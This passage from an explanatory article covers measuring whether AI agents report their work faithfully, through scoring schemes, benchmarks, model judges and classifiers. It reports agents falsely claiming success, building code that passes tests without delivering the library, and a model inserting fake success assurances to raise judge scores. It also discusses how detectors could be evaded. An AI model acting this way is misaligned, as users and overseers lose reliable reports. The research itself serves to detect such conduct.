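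| Agent states | True chance of success | User's decision | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | Check | 5 |
| 98% | 60% | Accept | 40 |
| 98% | 98% | Accept | 2 |
| 90% | 98% | Check | 5 |
| 30% | 60% | Check | 5 |

If an agent reports a 98% chance of success when the true chance is 60%, the user skips the check and the expected loss rises from 5 to 40. Understating 98% as 90% leads to an unneeded check, which adds only 3 to the expected loss. Reporting 30% instead of 60% doesn't affect this decision, because the user checks either way.

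Suppose half of an agent's tasks have a 98% chance of success and half have a 60% chance. If the agent reports these chances accurately, the user checks only the doubtful half, at an average cost of 3.5 per task. If the agent states 98% for everything and the user believes it, the average cost is 21. If overclaiming has taught the user to ignore the agent's figures, the user will check every task, at a cost of 5 each, including those for which 98% was accurate.

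A specific caveat can help more than a percentage because it reduces the work of checking. If all the doubt about the merge concerns the 12 pairs with different names, the user can read just those pairs, which takes, say, 1 unit of effort instead of the 5 needed to review the whole merge. The smaller check is worth making whenever the chance of success is below 99%.

Real checks miss things. If L is the loss from an undetected failure, s is the share of failures that a check finds and c is the cost of checking, the user should check when

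(1 − p) × s × L > c

If the check finds only half of all failures, the threshold falls from 95% to 90%. At p = 0.6, the agent should still check, but the user's expected loss is 25 (5 for the check and 20 from failures it misses) instead of 5.

### Scoring a report claim by claim

An evaluation of reports needs the agent's log, the final state of the system and the report itself. It could work in six steps.

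1. Split the report into separate claims that someone could check. "I merged 214 pairs and billing works" contains two.
2. Compare each claim with the log. Yang and colleagues require evidence about the same item, version and conditions as the claim. They don't count a claim as unfaithful just because the agent ran no test, since other records may support it.
3. Compare each claim with the final state.
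4. Score any stated probabilities with a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score.
5. Score omissions and needless caveats separately.
6. Plot the failure rate among accepted work against the share of work accepted.

The log and the final state can give different answers.

| | True in the final state | False in the final state |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported by the log** | "I merged 214 pairs," and the database agrees | "The backup finished," because the tool reported success, but the file is unreadable |
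| **Not supported by the log** | "Billing is not affected," which the agent never tested, but the invoices go out correctly | "I tested the backup," when the agent ran no test and the file is unreadable |

Scoring claims only on whether they are true would reward the lucky claim about billing and penalize the honest mistake about the first backup. The damaged file would go undetected if claims were scored only against the log.

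For the fifth step, the designers need a list of the gaps that matter in each task. A gap matters if knowing about it would change what the user does next. Suppose the merge has four: the 12 pairs, the people with two addresses, the untested restore and billing. An agent that lists thirty caveats, including all four, names every important gap, but only 13% of its caveats are important. An agent that mentions only billing names a quarter of the important gaps and nothing unimportant. A single combined score would not show whether an agent lists too many unimportant caveats or leaves out important gaps.

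Yang and colleagues propose a way to test the grader. The evaluator keeps the work fixed and writes three reports on it: one overstated, one faithful and one with too many hedges. The grader should give all three the same credit for the task and score the faithful one highest on reporting. The test includes the over-hedged report because a grader that penalises only false claims will favour agents that claim less. In one of their cases, an agent reported adding a tooltip in seven places but had missed one, a chart button. A faithful correction keeps the claim for the other six and flags the button, because withdrawing the whole claim would also remove true information.

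For the last step, suppose an agent makes ten merges and four fail. The evaluator ranks all ten by the agent's stated confidence, and the failures come fifth, eighth, ninth and tenth.

| Share accepted, most confident first | Failures among accepted merges |
|---|---|
| 40% | 0% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 70% | 14% |
| 80% | 25% |
| 100% | 40% |

If the agent had given every merge the same confidence, the expected failure rate would be 40% no matter what share of the merges the user accepted. If a check costs 5 and a failure costs 100, the user can accept work unchecked only where the failure rate is below 5%, which here means the 40% of merges with the highest confidence. But ten tasks are far too few to establish that. An evaluator would need at least 59 accepted tasks with no failures to be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%.

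### Finishing a task and declaring it finished

*Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) scores these two abilities separately. Its agents carry out tasks in simulated homes, such as turning on a lamp. An agent sees only first-person images, gets no signal that an action has worked, and must end with a report such as "success" or "fail". When the task is to find out whether an object is on or off, the report must give its state.

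The completion score W is 1 if the home ends in the right state and 0 otherwise. The benchmark score is

B = W × M

where M is 1 if the agent ends with a report that matches the true state, and 0 otherwise.

Two models with almost the same task completion rate (W) can have very different benchmark scores (B). Doubao-Seed-1.8 completed 40.4% of tasks and scored 37.1%, while InternVL3.5-38B completed 39.9% and scored 17.4%. InternVL often achieved the goal but kept going and ran out of steps without reporting completion. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4 more often made false reports.

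The researchers also tried telling agents whether each action had worked. This raised completion broadly, but it improved reporting only in models whose reports already tended to match the state of the home. Better information about individual actions may not be enough to make an agent's final report reliable.

B has a weakness as a measure of honest reporting because it is 0 whenever the task is incomplete, so an agent that falsely claims success scores the same as one that admits failure. An agent trained on B alone would have no reason to admit failure. Chen and colleagues label false reports separately, which avoids the problem as long as readers also check those labels. For delegated work, admitting failure deserves its own credit because it can save the user from a loss, which is 100 in the checking example.

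### Tasks where "not known" is the right answer

Some test tasks should have an outcome that the agent can't observe, such as whether billing still works after the merge. The agent should report that it doesn't know. A claim that billing works should be scored as wrong even if the invoices later go out correctly.

These tasks alone would reward an agent that always answers "not known". Each task should therefore have a second version in which the agent has access to a test copy of the billing system. In that version, "not known" is marked wrong because the agent could have found out. If the evaluator gives credit only when the agent gets both versions right, an agent that always answers "not known" scores zero.

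Designers can also test probabilities here. They could build a hidden billing system that keeps working after the merge in 70% of runs, chosen at random, and tell the agent that figure. The agent can't find out which kind of run it is in, so the correct answer is a 70% chance that billing still works.

Sometimes even the designers don't know what counts as success. If the company has never decided what "duplicate" means, no probability that the merge succeeded is correct. The evaluator can still score whether the agent stated which definition it used and who needs to decide on one.

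### Why model judges miss false success

Comparing every claim with the records is slow, so developers often have a language model read the agent's log and decide whether it succeeded. Advani tested how well five such judges, using five different prompts, could separate false successes from real ones in customer-service runs from tau2-bench. The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reading the run without its closing message, had an AUROC of only 0.64. Sonnet scored 0.58 when it could see the closing message, and 0.63 when it was given the benchmark's list of required actions, which the agents never saw.

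The judges relied heavily on confident wording. Advani also had them compare runs in which the agent falsely claimed success with runs in which it admitted failure. Although both kinds of run had failed, the judges consistently rated the admitted failures as more likely to have failed. A developer who used these judges to supply rewards would be penalizing agents for admitting failure.

Advani trained much simpler classifiers, which count words and pairs of words, and they did better than the judges. They reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks outside their training data. When they flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, they caught 72% of the false successes, while the best judge caught 13%. In 1,000 runs, a user would review 100, find about 50 false successes and 50 false alarms, and miss about 20 false successes.

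The comparison slightly favours the classifiers, because they were trained on thousands of labelled runs while the judges were given no examples. Advani also identified false successes partly by phrases in the closing message, but relearning those phrases doesn't seem to explain the result, because a classifier that wasn't given the closing message did almost as well (0.92 instead of 0.93, in an easier test where the same tasks could appear in training). On AppWorld, a classifier given only the agent's actions reached 0.95, but it was separating false successes from admitted failures, so this doesn't show that actions alone can distinguish false successes from real ones.

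### Would the classifiers survive agents that adapt?

Classifiers that depend on wording probably won't stay reliable for long. Even without any attempt at evasion, a classifier trained on airline tasks and tested on retail tasks, or the reverse, scored only about 0.69. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new field raised the score to between 0.79 and 0.83. A classifier trained on runs from 2024 scored about 0.73 on newer runs.

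Advani's test of deliberate rewording is harder to interpret. GPT-4o rewrote the closing messages of 50 admitted failures to confidently claim success, and the classifier changed its verdict on 10 of them. Advani treats those 10 changes as a vulnerability, but a perfect detector would have changed its verdict on all 50, because the rewriting turned admitted failures into false successes. The test also didn't measure what happens when an agent learns which phrases trigger the classifier.

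An agent trained against a wording classifier can change its phrasing without changing its work. A classifier based on actions is harder to evade because the agent has to act differently. Even so, the agent could learn to add pointless actions. Yang and colleagues warn that training against an imperfect detector may teach agents to evade it. They cite a model that simulated tool outputs and learned to insert assurances of success into them, which raised a judge's scores without making the outputs more accurate.

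Such a classifier is safest when it is used to choose which runs a person reviews and its outputs are kept out of the agent's training. Someone should also check a random sample of the runs it doesn't flag. If false successes become more common in that sample, the classifier has stopped working.

### Judges that check the log

Advani's judges were older models that had to reach one verdict on a whole run. FaithDetector, from Yang and colleagues, uses GPT-6 Astra to split a report into claims and compare each one with the log. Its instructions cover the kinds of false claim the researchers found in real sessions, such as crediting a test result to the wrong version. The researchers compared FaithDetector with the same model given the log and a one-line request to find unfaithful claims.

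| | Unfaithful claims caught | Flags that were correct | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 87% | 91% | 93% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one-line request | 60% | 79% | 80% |

Macro-F1 combines missed claims and false alarms into one score for faithful claims and another for unfaithful claims, then averages the two. Of 1,000 claims like those in the test, about 205 would be unfaithful. FaithDetector would catch 178 of them, miss 27 and wrongly flag 18 faithful claims.

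In one report, an agent claimed that a list had "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user scrolls. The code actually used a "Load more" button. FaithDetector detected this error, but the simpler method did not. FaithDetector can also be too strict. It rejected a claim that installing some software had created a file, because nobody had confirmed that the file existed, although the installation normally creates it.

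The result is promising, but the researchers labelled the test claims themselves and acknowledge that their labels may share errors with the detector. They also didn't test whether a longer general prompt would have narrowed the gap. FaithDetector compares claims with the log, so it would probably miss a wrong definition of "duplicate" if the log consistently reflected that definition.

Smyth and colleagues made their judge's job easier by first using a program to work out from the log which files the agent had opened. An evaluator of database work could similarly use a program to count records, orders and test runs. For its most serious cases, Transluce added a second model that made the best argument that the agent had not overstated its work, then decided whether the original verdict should stand.

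### When passing tests are misleading

All of these methods need some source of truth, usually a test suite. Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) show in *Building to the Test* how a test suite can fail in this role even when every test is sound. They had coding agents running Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 rebuild a web data table as a library that other programs could use. In 12 of the 18 runs, the agents could run 222 tests but could not see the tests' code. The tests ran on a demonstration page that was supposed to use the library.

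In 11 of those 12 runs, the result passed 221 or 222 tests. But in seven of the 11, the agent had written at least one main function, such as sorting, directly into the demonstration page, and the library's version was unused or missing. One agent reported that it had implemented sorting, selection and resizing, with "222 passed", although it had delivered a single 1,758-line file and no library.

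The researchers confirmed the problem by disabling parts of the library. In one run, the page still passed all 29 column-resizing tests, so it couldn't have been using the library to resize columns. In a run with a genuine library, the same change made 12 of the 29 tests fail. A company can test an agent's claim that a new rule prevents duplicate sign-ups the same way, by switching the rule off and seeing whether the test still passes.

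In the six runs without access to the tests, the agents built real but unfinished libraries that passed between 148 and 189 tests. Ranking the runs by test score would therefore have placed some with a missing library above some with a real one. The study covered only one task and two agents, so it can't establish how common this is.

### Expert review

Experts can check for things that tests don't cover. In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* compared tests with manual review on 18 tasks from large open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code passed the human-written tests 38% of the time, but none of the 15 attempts that METR manually reviewed was ready to merge. The four reviewed attempts that had passed the tests still needed an estimated 26 minutes of further work, mostly on tests, documentation and style. That estimate is rough because the sample is so small.

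In a larger study from March 2026, METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 patches from agents without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency between reviewers. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the agents couldn't respond to feedback, so current agents may well do better.

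METR made that adjustment by mixing in 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of them. Expert review is therefore noisy too, and the noise distorts calibration scores. If reviewers reject 32% of good work, an agent that always succeeds and states 100% confidence will look overconfident by 32 points. Evaluators should include some work they know to be good, as METR did, and have more than one expert review disputed cases.

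Tests have the same problem. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken, and *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* reports that its own tests or specifications may be at fault in a third of agents' failures. Kaddour and colleagues measured overconfidence on SWE-Bench Pro, so broken tasks may have inflated their results. Broken tasks are unlikely to explain all of the overconfidence, because they would account for only about 30 points even if every one had rejected correct work, and ordinary reviewers of finished patches overestimated success by 34 to 55 points.

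### Planted defects and delayed outcomes

An evaluator can also set up cases with known answers in advance, as Smyth and colleagues did by planting defects. Before running any agents, they listed every line needed to identify each defect. They then confirmed that a model given only the relevant files reported the defect, that it stopped reporting the defect once they removed it, and that every listed file was necessary. For the customer database, an evaluator could add 20 couples who share an account and 20 people with two addresses to a test copy, then compare the agent's claims with what happened to those 40 cases.

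Planted defects reveal only the kinds of mistake the evaluator thought of, and an agent may notice that some records look artificial. Planted defects work best for testing claims about coverage, such as "I reviewed every pair with different names".

For other claims, the evaluator has to wait for the outcome. The company can store the probability the agent stated on the day of the merge and score it when the invoices go out. This works only if the company also records what users do in the meantime. If users recheck the merges the agent doubted and repair the faults, those merges won't produce failed invoices, and the agent's doubts will look unjustified. The company should count the repaired faults as failures and also recheck a random sample of the merges the agent was sure about.

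The user's next message is a quicker signal. The measurement page for *SWE-chat* counts an agent's work as accepted unless the developer pushes back in the next message. This signal is easy to collect, but it counts a user who hasn't noticed a problem as satisfied. The user who reads "Done!" may thank the agent on the day of the merge and discover the failed invoices weeks later.
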